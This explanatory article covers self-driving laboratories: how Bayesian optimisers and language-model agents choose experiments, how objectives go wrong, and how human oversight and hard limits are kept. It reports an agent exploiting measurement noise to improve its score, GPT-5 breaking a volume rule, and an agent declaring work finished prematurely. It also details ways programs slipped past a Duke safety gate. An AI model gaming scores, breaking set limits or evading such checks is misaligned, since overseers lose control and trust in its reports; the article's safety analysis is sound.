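# When AI chooses the experiments: wrong objectives and loss of human oversight in automated laboratories

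## How an automated laboratory chooses its next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build these laboratories to search through more recipes and settings than anyone could try one by one. People set the aim and supply the equipment, but once a run begins, the software may make dozens or thousands of choices before a scientist looks at the outcome. It chooses by trying to raise or lower a number. If that number does not match what the scientists care about, the software can improve it without giving them what they wanted. If the software also chooses too quickly for scientists to check, or in ways nobody can follow, they may discover the problem only after using up the samples and money.

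### The experiment loop

A campaign is a series of experiments with a single stated aim. In each cycle, the software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and an instrument measures the result. The software then adds the measurement to its data, revises its predictions and proposes the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls an automated laboratory self-driving only when this closed loop includes choosing and interpreting the experiments. A laboratory where a robot pipettes a fixed list of 96 mixtures overnight is automated, but it would become self-driving if the software used the results of the first twelve mixtures to choose the thirteenth.

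Laboratories that choose their own experiments predate the current interest in AI. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) dates the first published chemistry system that optimised its own reactions to 1988. The robot scientist Adam, described by King and colleagues in 2004 and 2009, represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic and ran experiments to decide between them. Its successor Eve (2015) screened drug candidates, and King regards it as the direct ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. In 2020 a mobile robot completed 688 experiments on photocatalysts in eight days. In 2023 A-Lab, in Berkeley, reported dozens of new inorganic materials, but the paper needed correction after outside researchers questioned it (*The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Scientific American). Language models have since begun directing experiments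 too, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which directed more than 30,000 protein-making experiments over six months.

Researchers in the field often practise on colour mixing, because it is cheap and harmless and needs the same liquid handling as much of chemistry and biology. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built from commercial equipment. A robot dispenses red, yellow and blue dye (grocery-store food colouring in water) and plain water into one small well, always 250 microlitres in total. A plate reader then measures the mixture's absorbance (how strongly it blocks light) at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres. The software must match the absorbance of a target mixture without being given its recipe.

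In symbols, the software looks for non-negative volumes x₁ to x₄ that add up to 250 microlitres and minimise the distance between the measured absorbances S(x) and the target absorbances y. That distance is the objective, the quantity the system must minimise or maximise. Even in steps of one microlitre, there are about 2.7 million possible mixtures. The robot needs roughly four and a half minutes for each, so trying them all would take about 23 years.

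### One step of Bayesian optimisation

Automated laboratories usually avoid trying every possible experiment by using Bayesian optimisation, which has two parts. A statistical model, called the surrogate model, predicts the outcome of each untried experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A rule, called the acquisition function, then uses those predictions to choose the next experiment. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rule balances experiments that already look promising against those that would give the model the most information.

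A small invented case shows the trade. Suppose a colour match earns a score from 0 to 100, higher being better, and the surrogate model has predictions for three candidate mixtures. One simple acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, gives each candidate the value

μ + κσ

where μ is the predicted score (the mean), σ is the uncertainty (one standard deviation), and κ is a number that people set beforehand. Here κ is 2.

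| Candidate | Predicted score μ | Uncertainty σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the best mixture so far | 80 | 2 | 84 |
| B, in a region with few measurements | 74 | 6 | 86 |
| C, far from every measurement | 60 | 9 | 78 |

The laboratory mixes B, although A has the higher predicted score. The model is already fairly sure about A, so A is unlikely to score much above 84 and mixing it would provide little new information. B could plausibly score higher. C is even more uncertain, but its predicted score is too low for the uncertainty to make up for. With κ below 1.5 the rule would pick A, and with κ above about 4.7 it would pick C, so whoever sets κ decides how strongly the campaign favours uncertain candidates over those with high predicted scores.

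Now the robot mixes B and the instrument returns a score of 70, with a measurement error of about 2. The model combines its old prediction with the new reading, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Its estimate for B drops to 70.4 and its uncertainty to 1.9, so B's upper bound falls to 74.2 and A is next in line. Had the reading been 88, the estimate would have risen to 86.6 and the upper bound to 90.4, and the following experiments would have stayed near B. (A real surrogate model would also shift its predictions for mixtures similar to B. The example leaves A and C alone to keep the arithmetic short.)

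The Bayesian campaigns of Qin and colleagues applied the same principle with more elaborate methods. Their surrogate was a set of three Gaussian processes, one for each wavelength. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the points already measured. The first 12 mixtures of each campaign were random, to give the model initial data, and the acquisition function chose the other 36 one at a time. It was a form of expected improvement, which scores a candidate by how much it would beat the best result so far, averaged over the outcomes possible under the model, so it too can favour an uncertain candidate.

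### A language model in the same seat

A language-model agent is a language model that plans, calls tools or instruments, and acts on the results. Qin and colleagues replaced the Bayesian optimiser with an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and kept the robot, plate reader and targets the same. At each turn, the agent received the mixtures and measurements so far. It could run Python code any number of times before proposing one mixture. The instructions referred only to inputs x and outputs y, so the agent could not use knowledge of colour.

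In all three campaigns, the agent began with equal parts of the four liquids and then tried each liquid alone. After these five mixtures, it fitted straight lines and several kinds of saturating curve to the data, tried small changes to the best mixtures, and checked whether the instrument was drifting. In effect, it built its own surrogate models. A standard package for Bayesian optimisation was available, but the agent never used it for this.

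Each method ran one campaign of 48 mixtures on each of three targets. The table shows how many mixtures each method needed to match the target within the plate reader's stated accuracy, and its smallest error in the campaign, in units of absorbance.

| Target | Mixtures needed, Bayesian | Mixtures needed, agent | Smallest error, Bayesian | Smallest error, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
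| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | no match in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

The agent matched every target first, using 52% fewer mixtures than the Bayesian optimiser on target 1 and 32% fewer on target 2. Much of that lead comes from the opening. The Bayesian optimiser began with 12 random mixtures, and on targets 1 and 3 the agent found its match before these were finished. Excluding both openings, the agent needed 5 mixtures and the Bayesian optimiser 9 on target 1, and 18 and 22 respectively on target 2. A shorter and better-planned start for the Bayesian optimiser might close some of the gap. The opening is a less convincing explanation for target 3, where the Bayesian campaign settled into a narrow range of reds and stayed there. On target 2, however, the Bayesian optimiser ended with the closer match. Each method ran only one campaign per target, so chance could account for much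 of these differences, and Qin and colleagues say that a firmer conclusion may need more experiments.

The agent and the Bayesian optimiser differed little in speed or cost. The agent took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and the optimiser took 16. The agent's three campaigns cost $20.83 in model fees.

The larger difference is in explaining afterwards why the laboratory made a particular mixture. For the Bayesian step above, anyone with the data, the model's settings and the value of κ can redo the calculation, get 84, 86 and 78, and arrive at B. Real software searches a continuous range from random starting points, so repeating the calculation exactly also requires the random seed, but the rule is written down and gives every candidate a value.

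The agent has no such rule. A language model usually generates its text by sampling, so the same history can lead to a different proposal on a second try, and a company that hosts a model can alter or withdraw it. Some of the work can still be checked, because the Python code that fitted a curve will fit the same curve again. But the agent followed no formula when it chose that curve over a straight line, or when it went from the curve to a proposal. Qin and colleagues saved the agent's stated reason for every mixture, which helps a reader follow the campaign, but the model generates that reason too, and it may not describe what produced the choice. Chen and colleagues warn that a language model's suggestions can be hard to reproduce unless other tools check them. A log would let a reader trace a choice, though not recompute it, and they want the laboratory to record what information the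 model used, which tools it called, which limits the software checked and which experiment the machines finally ran.

### Which decisions people hand over

Choosing the next experiment is only one of the decisions in a campaign, and a laboratory can delegate it while people keep the rest. Somebody also has to set the aim, express it as an objective, fix the search range, interpret the measurements and decide when to stop. Interpretation includes deciding whether a small difference from the target is real or only noise. In the colour-mixing campaigns, people set the aim (a matching colour), the objective (a distance at three wavelengths) and the range (four liquids, 250 microlitres), and they fixed the stopping point in advance at 48 mixtures. The agent chose the experiments and did a large share of the interpretation, since it judged when the remaining error was noise.

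The founders of Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robots ran the GPT-5 protein experiments, similarly say in Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that people must still supply the right questions and constraints. A constraint is a limit on what the system may try, enforced separately from the objective.

Researchers have proposed several scales for how much of the work a laboratory delegates to machines. One that Tobias and Wahab describe rates software and hardware separately, each from 0 to 3. At a software rating of 0, people choose every experiment. At 1, the computer chooses for a single cycle, and at 2 for many cycles in a row, in both cases within a range that people have set. At 3, the computer sets the range too. The hardware rating runs from manual work to a laboratory where people only restock, reset and maintain the machines.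 The two ratings combine into an overall level from 0 to 5. Level 4 requires at least a 2 on both ratings. Level 5 requires a 3 on both, and no laboratory had reached it when Tobias and Wahab wrote in July 2025.

The colour mixer, which mixes food colouring, qualifies for Level 4 under these rules. The scale therefore measures only how much of the work people have handed over. It does not cover how difficult or well judged that work is, who wrote the objective, who interprets the results or who may stop the campaign.

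### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory for experiments on DNA and RNA at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also delegates the search range. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. An earlier preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes the design in detail. A user types a request in ordinary language, and six language-model agents divide up the work. One plans the procedure, helped by a second that searches the literature. The other four track the reagents in stock, suggest why a result was poor, write the code for the instruments, and schedule and run that code.

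In one demonstration, the user asked for a way to build DNA strands with enzymes that gave the highest possible yield in the least time, with yield taking priority. Yield means the share of strands that correctly gain the next letter in each cycle of synthesis. The agents compared two washing buffers and kept the better one. They then added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt, the enzyme and the DNA building blocks. No person had listed these options for them. Over successive rounds, the yield rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. The planning agent next tried a shorter reaction time and stopped after the yield fell to 97.8%.

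The agent gave up the faster reaction because the request put yield first without saying how much yield could be given up to save a minute. The loss was about a fifth of a percentage point, which a chemist in a hurry might have accepted. A separate analysis of an eight-letter strand found an average yield of 97.7% per letter, which Wu and colleagues call comparable to the best results achieved by hand. At that rate, about 83% of eight-letter strands come out complete.

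In the longest demonstration, the laboratory stored a sentence in DNA and read it back intact. In the preprint's version, the agents encoded a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in 78 short strands, which the laboratory built, stored and sequenced in 162.9 hours, using 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps. People only topped up reagents during the run. In *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, the Chinese science reporter 江 (2026) writes that the version in *Nature* took 11,382 hardware operations and also recovered the sentence accurately.

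*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) gives a longer list of human contributions, drawn from the *Nature* paper. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, replenished supplies, helped after a few equipment failures, and interpreted some of the results. Only the interpretation was a scientific decision, but it was an important one. On the scale above, AutoDNA would arguably count as Level 5, because its agents assembled their own search range while people mostly stocked and repaired the equipment. The human interpretation would not lower the rating, because the scale does not take interpretation into account.

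### Wrong objectives and lost oversight

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the stated objective and the scientists' aim, so a better score may not mean a better result. The colour-mixing campaigns contain two harmless cases. On target 2, the Bayesian optimiser and the agent finished with mixtures of visibly different colours, although the two had similar absorbances at the three measured wavelengths. The agent had concluded during that campaign that the amount of red dye was unimportant. This was probably correct as far as the score was concerned, because red food colouring typically absorbs most strongly near 500 nanometres, where the plate reader had no filter. A scientist who wanted a particular colour could therefore have received a mixture with an excellent score but the wrong colour.

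In the other case, the agent took advantage of measurement noise. A plate reader gives slightly different readings for identical mixtures, so a laboratory that keeps its best single reading can improve its record by repeating a mixture until it gets a lucky reading. On target 1, the agent reached its best result at the 20th mixture and used the remaining 28 for near-repeats. On target 3, it ran simulations to work out how best to exploit favourable noise. Repeating mixtures to get lucky readings could not produce a better mixture, and it used up experiments, which matters little with food colouring but a great deal with a scarce reagent.

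Human oversight is people's ability to understand what the system is doing soon enough to act, and to change or stop it. People can lose oversight if they can't understand the reasons for a choice, if they get the explanation only after the experiment is over, or if they have no practical way to interrupt. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks raising this worry about AutoDNA: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, answered that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan that requires a person's authorisation at certain steps and provides the means to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

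A wrong objective and a loss of oversight can each occur without the other. Suppose a technician sits beside the colour mixer, understands each proposal before the robot acts on it, and can stop the robot at any time. She has full oversight, but the campaign can still end in the wrong colour because the score covers only three wavelengths. Now suppose her colleague fits an instrument that measures the whole visible spectrum, then lets the machine run overnight with no log, no alarm and no way to pause it. The objective is sound and the colour comes out right, but if the objective had been wrong, nobody could have found out or stepped in before the run ended.

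## Turning a scientific aim into an objective and a set of limits

A chemist may want "a better catalyst" and an engineer "an alloy for turbine blades", but the software in a self-driving laboratory needs a number to raise or lower and a list of things it may not do. People must decide which properties count, how much of one to give up for another, and which limits must hold whatever the result. They must also decide whether the campaign should find a good material or explain how a family of materials behaves. If they leave one of these decisions open, the software makes it for them, as AutoDNA's agents did when they weighed yield against time.

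### One number or several

Scientists rarely judge a material by a single property. A turbine-blade alloy has to be strong when hot, but it must also be light and must not crack. The simplest way to combine such demands is a weighted sum, which multiplies each property by a weight and adds the results. For strength and ductility (how far a metal stretches before it breaks), the score is

w × strength + (1 − w) × ductility

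where w is a number between 0 and 1 that people choose. The table applies this formula to three invented alloys, with each property on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Alloy | Strength | Ductility | Score, w = 0.51 | Score, w = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 20 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| Ductile | 20 | 90 | 54.3 | 55.7 |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

If the weight on strength, w, is 0.51, the campaign ends with a strong, brittle alloy, but if w is 0.49, it ends with a soft, ductile one. Few engineers could say which of those weights is right. The scoring scale matters as much as the weights. If someone raised the strength needed to score 100 by a tenth, every strength score would fall, and the ductile alloy would win even with w at 0.51.

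The balanced alloy never gets the highest score, whatever the weights. It scores 50, while the scores of the strong and ductile alloys always add up to 110, so at least one of them scores 55 or more. Yet an engineer might well prefer the balanced alloy, since neither of the others is better on both properties.

The Pareto front is the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. All three alloys are on the front. A fourth alloy with a strength of 45 and a ductility of 40 would not be, because the balanced alloy is better on both. On a graph of strength against ductility, the balanced alloy lies below the straight line that joins the other two, so the front bends inward there. A weighted sum can never select an option inside such a concave part of the front. If the balanced alloy had scored 60 on both properties, it would have been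 above the line and would have had the highest weighted sum for any w between about 0.43 and 0.57.

A campaign can avoid the problem by mapping the front and leaving the choice to people. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* describes a group of chemists who first combined aims such as yield and cost into one number, and later moved to algorithms that handle several objectives. But Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Autonomous Experimentation* that mapping a whole front usually takes too many experiments, and that nobody would use many of the options at its ends. They add that people struggle to choose among the options when more than a few properties are involved.

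An easier alternative is to turn one property into a limit. If the engineer asks for the strongest alloy with a ductility of at least 40, the balanced alloy ranks above the ductile one, and the limit excludes the strong one. She still has to choose the 40, but she can check it against what a turbine blade needs more easily than she could check a weight of 0.51.

### Performance or knowledge

Some campaigns have no best result to find. For example, a physicist may want to know how a crystal's structure changes with temperature. A campaign that maximises a property will take most of its measurements close to the best result so far, which may be a poor way to learn about other conditions.

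When the aim is knowledge, one simple objective is to measure wherever the surrogate model is most uncertain. In the earlier example of Bayesian optimisation, this rule would pick the colour mixture far from every measurement, even though it had the lowest predicted score of the three. With a standard Gaussian process, however, the rule tends to spread measurements evenly, including over ranges where nothing changes.

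Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory's X-ray facility work differently. They measure each region at least once and then concentrate on places where the readings change quickly. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, turned this habit into a formula. The value of measurement i is

U(i) = Σⱼ g(yᵢ, yⱼ) × exp(−½ × [h(xᵢ, xⱼ) / h_min(i)]²)

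Here x stands for the settings of an experiment and y for its reading. The function g is the difference between two readings, h is the distance between two settings, and h_min is the distance from measurement i to its nearest neighbour. The sum runs over all measurements so far. A measurement gets a high value if its reading differs sharply from readings taken at similar settings.

Suppose a laboratory measures a sample at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C and gets readings of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The formula gives these measurements values of 0.1, 1.5, 7.4, 7.5 and 1.5. Using a surrogate model fitted to these values, the software would tend to measure next between 20 and 30 °C, where the jump must be. A campaign that maximised the reading itself would stay at 30 °C or above and might never locate the jump. Dividing by h_min keeps the software from measuring around the jump forever, because distances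 count for more as measurements get closer together.

Carbone and colleagues compared this method with measuring on an evenly spaced grid, as many scientists at such facilities do. In simulated X-ray measurements of a material with four crystal phases, repeated 300 times, the method reconstructed the material with about a tenth of the grid's error. Its advantage was similar in a simulation with two phases and a wavy boundary.

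The method lost its advantage on data the facility had recorded from barium titanate, a crystal whose four structures are hard to tell apart. With raw readings, it did about as well as the grid. Carbone and colleagues then added a neural network trained to recognise the four structures, and the measurements clustered around the transitions. The grid could still reconstruct the overall composition at least as well, because the transitions in this sample looked gradual.

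They also found that the formula can overvalue noise, since a region with erratic readings resembles one where the material is changing. An objective meant to gain knowledge can therefore be misspecified too, because a change in the readings may not be worth understanding.

### Three objectives for one catalyst laboratory

Flex-Cat, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University, shows how much the objective determines what a campaign finds. It studies a reaction that turns propylene into aldehydes, which manufacturers use to make plastics and solvents. The reaction produces a linear aldehyde, with its carbon atoms in a straight chain, and a branched one, with a side branch. It uses a rhodium catalyst, and a molecule attached to the rhodium, called a ligand, influences which aldehyde forms.

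The laboratory ran 680 experiments with 16 ligands in three campaigns, according to NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026). One campaign was aimed at the branched product, another at the linear product, and the last at ligands that could favour either product depending on conditions such as temperature and pressure. All three searched for trade-offs among several objectives. An earlier version of the laboratory, Fast-Cat, had done this for one ligand at a time, mapping its Pareto front in five days.

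The campaigns raised the catalyst's speed more than 2.5-fold and found ligands that switch between products. The researchers then repeated the best recipes in a 20-millilitre reactor, ten times the original volume, which usefully tested whether the results held outside tiny reactors.

A ligand that gave almost pure linear product under all conditions would have been an excellent result in the linear campaign but useless in the switching campaign, even though both used the same robots, reaction and ligands. Chemists might have found the switching ligands by combining data from the other two campaigns, but only if both had happened to test the same ligand thoroughly.

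### When nobody can write the aim down

Experts can sometimes recognise a good result without being able to give a formula for it. Physicists at the fusion company Tri Alpha Energy had this problem with C-2U, a machine that makes and heats plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons). They had no agreed measure of how good a plasma was, and they did not fully know which settings would damage the machine. *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment* (Baltz, Trask and colleagues, 2017) describes the Optometrist Algorithm, the method that Google and the company developed. It resembles an eye test, in which a patient compares two lenses and picks the clearer one.

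The team first combined the machine's many settings into fewer than 30 controls. Each day the physicists repeated a few recent plasma shots and chose the best as a reference. The software then changed all the active controls at once by random percentages, usually small but occasionally large, and the machine fired a new shot. A physicist compared the measurements from both shots and judged the new one better, worse or about the same. Unless it was worse, it became the new reference. Accepting shots that were only about as good helped the search move on from settings that were better than any similar ones but not the best overall.

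The team fired 150 shots this way over seven days in September 2015, plus about 40 to set the references. In the best shot, the ions reached 680 electronvolts after 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 370 in a typical shot. The plasma gained energy at more than 0.1 megawatts, whereas plasmas in the machine typically lost 0.6 to 1 megawatt. C-2U had never achieved net heating before. Two direct repeats three days later also gained energy. According to the abstract, the energy loss rate fell by more than half, but in the text the halving applies to heat conduction by electrons. The overall rate fell from about 1,250 per second to 1,000 or less, a reduction of at least a fifth.

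At first, the physicists wanted to keep the plasma stable for longer and ignored the ion temperature. Then the operator noticed brief rises in energy, and they decided to pursue those. Software that maximised a fixed score for stability would not have changed its goal. The physicist could also reject a shot that looked excellent but seemed likely to damage the machine, but only after the machine had fired it once.

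This approach requires an expert's attention at every step. A person can keep up with a machine that fires every eight minutes, but not with one that runs hundreds of reactions in parallel. The expert's standard is also unwritten, so nobody can recalculate the choices later, and another physicist might have chosen differently. Baltz and colleagues compared the record shots with the machine's usual ones, so their result doesn't show how well physicists alone, or a different algorithm, would have done with the same 150 shots.

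Khatamsaz and colleagues tried to keep the comparisons while asking less of the expert. Their method searches over different statements of the problem, such as different sets of weights, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for the best alloy under a single statement. In each round, the software picks a set of weights, finds the alloy that solves the resulting problem, and records how much the expert likes that alloy. A surrogate model learns which weights lead to alloys the expert prefers, and an acquisition function picks the next set.

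Here the weights mark a starting point on the line (or flat surface) that joins the best alloys for each single property, and the software searches from there at a fixed angle. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, this search can reach alloys in a concave part of the front, like the balanced one in the example above.

Khatamsaz and colleagues intend the expert to give preferences by comparing pairs of alloys, much as the physicists did with plasma shots. In the published demonstration, however, formulas took the expert's place and computer models supplied the alloys' properties. The formulas scored four properties, and the total was

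1.5 × ductility + 1.3 × strength + density + solidification range

where each name stands for a score, so that a lighter alloy gets more for density. The score for strength almost stopped rising at 200 megapascals, and the winning alloy came out just above that, at 206.6. In 30 simulated campaigns of 40 rounds each, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

This demonstration shows that the search can recover a preference somebody has already written down, but not yet that it can draw one out of a person, who may be inconsistent or change their mind. The numbers 1.5 and 1.3 are also weights, which people chose from experience. Still, the levelling-off improves on a plain weighted sum. If neither property in the earlier example earned points above 50, equal weights would give the strong alloy and the ductile alloy 35 each and the balanced alloy 50.

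### Changing the objective midway

Real campaigns often change their goals. Khatamsaz and colleagues describe an earlier search, carried out by some of them, for tungsten alloys that could work above 2,000 °C. Alloys in the first batch had to contain a minimum amount of tungsten, keep a single crystal structure when hot, and have a yield strength (the stress at which a metal bends permanently) above 50 megapascals at 2,000 °C. For the second batch, the team raised the required melting temperature and added tests of ductility. For the third, it lowered the strength requirement to 40 megapascals to allow for greater ductility. The team then replaced simple filtering with a combined score, and for the fifth batch it allowed rhenium and added measures of how well the alloys could be 3D-printed.

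Each change may have been sensible, since the team was learning what such alloys can do. But an alloy with a strength of 45 megapascals would have failed the requirement in the first batch and met it in the third. A team that keeps relaxing its requirements will eventually find something that meets them, and if it reports only the final version, readers will see a success without knowing that the original plan failed. Khatamsaz and colleagues published the sequence of changes, so readers can judge it.

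Other teams that change their objective can protect themselves by keeping the original and reporting their best result under both. They should also state whether they made the change before or after seeing the results that score better under the new objective. A new objective prompted by a surprising result needs fresh experiments to test it, because the result may have been luck. The repeats on C-2U served this purpose.

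### Penalties and hard constraints

People can build a limit into the objective as a penalty that lowers an experiment's score, or keep it separate as a hard constraint that rules the experiment out whatever its score. The difference matters most when breaking the limit brings a large gain.

A hypothetical reactor is safe up to 20 bar. The software's objective is the yield in per cent, minus one point for every bar above 20. Recipe 1 gives a yield of 70% at 18 bar and scores 70. Recipe 2 gives 90% at 30 bar, loses ten points and scores 80. The software chooses Recipe 2, at one and a half times the safe pressure, because the extra yield adds 20 points and the pressure penalty removes only ten.

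Raising the penalty to three points per bar lowers Recipe 2's score to 60, so Recipe 1 scores higher. But a third recipe, with a yield of 74% at 21 bar, would then score 71 and beat both. A high enough penalty would rule that one out too, but people would have to know in advance the largest gain that any forbidden experiment could offer. A hard constraint at 20 bar doesn't require this knowledge, because software outside the optimiser rejects any recipe above that pressure, whatever its yield.

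Penalties suit things that people are willing to trade off, such as time or spending on reagents, but they are a poor way to protect equipment or people. Written instructions to a language model are not a hard constraint either. GPT-5, for example, broke a rule about volumes in its protein-making campaign.

Laboratories enforce hard constraints in software and in hardware. A schema check is a program that tests whether a proposed experiment has all the required entries, in the right units and within the permitted ranges. For the colour mixer, it could require four volumes, none of them negative, that add up to 250 microlitres. The check can stop a bad experiment before it uses any material. A hardware interlock is a physical device that stops a dangerous action whatever the software commands, so it still works when the schema check contains a mistake or the software bypasses the check. One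 example is a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a door.

### Limits that only failures reveal

Some limits, such as a reactor's pressure rating, are known before the campaign starts. Others are discovered only when experiments fail, for example because a compound decomposes or a reaction yields too little to measure. Many laboratories give every failed experiment the worst score so far. The surrogate model then also lowers its predictions for similar experiments, so the search may miss the best recipes if they are close to ones that fail.

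*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compared this practice with methods that use a second model to predict the probability that an experiment will work. One method multiplies that probability by the value from the acquisition function. A candidate with a value of 10 and a 40% chance of working scores 4, so it ranks below one with a value of 6 and a 90% chance, which scores 5.4. Another method considers only candidates whose chance of working exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.

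On four standard test functions with continuous settings, giving failures the worst score kept them to 3–9% of experiments. But this approach generally found good results more slowly than the methods with a second model and moderate caution. When the software ignored failures, it could propose the same impossible experiment repeatedly.

The benefit was smaller in a more realistic test, which used existing calculations for 1,276 possible solar-cell materials. Only 111 were stable, and seven had the desired properties. With the 50% threshold, the software tried about 52 materials on average, about 39 of which failed, before it found one of the seven. The result was nearly the same when it gave failures the worst score, with about 54 tries and 43 failures. When it ignored failures, it needed about 114 tries, of which 99 failed.

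These counts follow from the percentages that Hickman and colleagues report. By these counts, using the threshold led to about 60 fewer failures than ignoring them did. Hickman and colleagues put the reduction at about 180, apparently because they applied a 14% reduction to all 1,276 materials, although the average search tried far fewer.

All these methods learn where the limit is by crossing it. Hickman and colleagues assume that a failed experiment is inconvenient rather than catastrophic, and they leave out safe optimisation, in which the software must never cross the limit. A laboratory can use these methods to find out which compounds fall apart, but it should not use them to find the pressure at which its reactor bursts.

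### A safety gate for a trapped-ion experiment

Limits are harder to enforce when a language-model agent writes its own control code, because people cannot list in advance every program it might write. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety gate for such code, built at Duke University. The experiment uses electric fields to hold two ions, a charged atom and a charged molecule, in a vacuum, and lasers to cool and probe them. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the control programs.

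The agent could not send anything to the equipment directly. Every command went to the gate, which forwarded it only with an authorisation token, a digital permit tied to the exact contents of that command. Before issuing a token for a new program, the gate took these steps:

1. It scanned the program's text for forbidden instructions, such as commands that would reach the host computer.
2. It ran the program on a simulation of the equipment and listed every operation that the real devices would perform.
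3. It compared each operation with limits that the operator had set for that device, such as a maximum voltage or laser frequency.
4. If everything was within the limits, it issued a token that worked only once. If an operation exceeded a limit, it blocked the program. If the program used a device with no stated limits, it blocked the program and referred it to a person.

The agent needed a token from a person to take any action that could cause irreversible damage. The researchers also prevented it from using some equipment at all. The gate rejected any program that operated the valve for letting oxygen into the vacuum, and the agent had no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

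The gate did not use a language model to make decisions, so the agent could not influence them with a persuasive explanation. The gate was also separate from the objective, so better experimental results could not compensate for breaking a limit.

Wang and colleagues tested the gate with 1,932 programs, many of them written to get past it. It approved all 631 legitimate calibration programs and rejected every direct attempt to push a listed device past its limit, including attempts that built up over repeated steps. Other programs got through, some by disguising a forbidden instruction in a form that the text scan did not recognise and others by using device features that the simulation did not reproduce. The researchers also left open a way for files to run without review, because closing it would have slowed the agent down.

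One gap is that the simulation always returns zero when a program counts the light particles coming from an ion. If the program does one thing after a count of zero and something else after a higher count, the gate checks only the first. The text scan rejects the obvious programs of this kind, but a programmer can write the same logic indirectly. The gate also stores its approvals, so if the operator tightens a limit and forgets to cancel them, an earlier program can still run under the looser limit. Wang and colleagues designed the gate to catch an agent's honest mistakes, and the evidence that it does so is good. The evidence that it would stop an agent that deliberately tries to get around it is weaker.

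### The Model Hardware Standard

The gate at Duke works with one control system, whereas Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard is an attempt to give many kinds of equipment a common way to state their limits. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*). It provides a standard driver (the software that connects a computer to a device) with simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Users describe each device in ordinary language, including facts the code would not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver turns these descriptions into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and, in Anthropic's words, "what safety limits will be enforced". The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and angles of a robot arm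 as examples of such limits.

A shared format could spare each laboratory from writing limits into its own code, where the next user may not find them. The agent could also read the limits before planning an experiment and avoid wasting attempts on commands that the driver will refuse. But the file contains only what people put into it, so if nobody mentions that a particular pump overheats after an hour, the agent has no reason to expect it. The Duke gate has the same weakness, since it protects only the devices the operator has listed, up to the limits the operator has entered.

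Anthropic plans to develop safety tests with its partners before making the standard open source, and it acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech were using the standard to automate a protein measurement when foam in the samples caused errors. They had to guide Claude to see that the cause was physical and not a software bug. A limit on pump speed or arm position would not have helped, because no device was doing anything forbidden.

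### Safe experiments with the wrong aim

All these safeguards check whether an experiment is allowed, not whether it is worth doing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a program can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless sequence, and they expect the agent to notice such errors from its own results.

Their longest experiment gives reason to doubt this. The agent was trying to cancel magnetic interference from mains electricity, which disturbs the ion's quantum state. It eventually extended the state's survival time from about 0.18 to 1.5 milliseconds, but it needed repeated help. The operator had to tell it to judge success by survival time instead of an indirect measure, the errors left over in the ion's spectrum. The operator also spotted faults in the curve-fitting that would have exaggerated the survival time. The agent declared the work finished too early several times.

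Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the physics questions separately, and it answered them correctly. They conclude that it had the knowledge but failed to notice when its approach needed to change. They base this on a single campaign, so other agents and experiments may differ. The gate could not have detected the mistake, because it checked voltages and frequencies, which were within their limits even when the agent was pursuing the wrong measure.

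A schema check would also have passed every mixture in the colour-mixing campaigns, including at least one that had an excellent score but was the wrong colour.

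## Choosing the measurement that stands in for the aim

The colour-mixing campaigns could end in the wrong colour because they used absorbance at three wavelengths as a proxy for colour. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one they care about, and most campaigns rely on one. For example, a battery researcher who wants a cell that charges quickly may measure how well the electrolyte conducts, because testing a liquid is much faster than building a cell and charging it until it fails.

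A proxy can agree closely with the aim on ordinary samples and still mislead a campaign. The software keeps the samples with the highest readings, which are also the ones whose readings are most likely to have been raised by errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control.

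### Four ways for a proxy to fail

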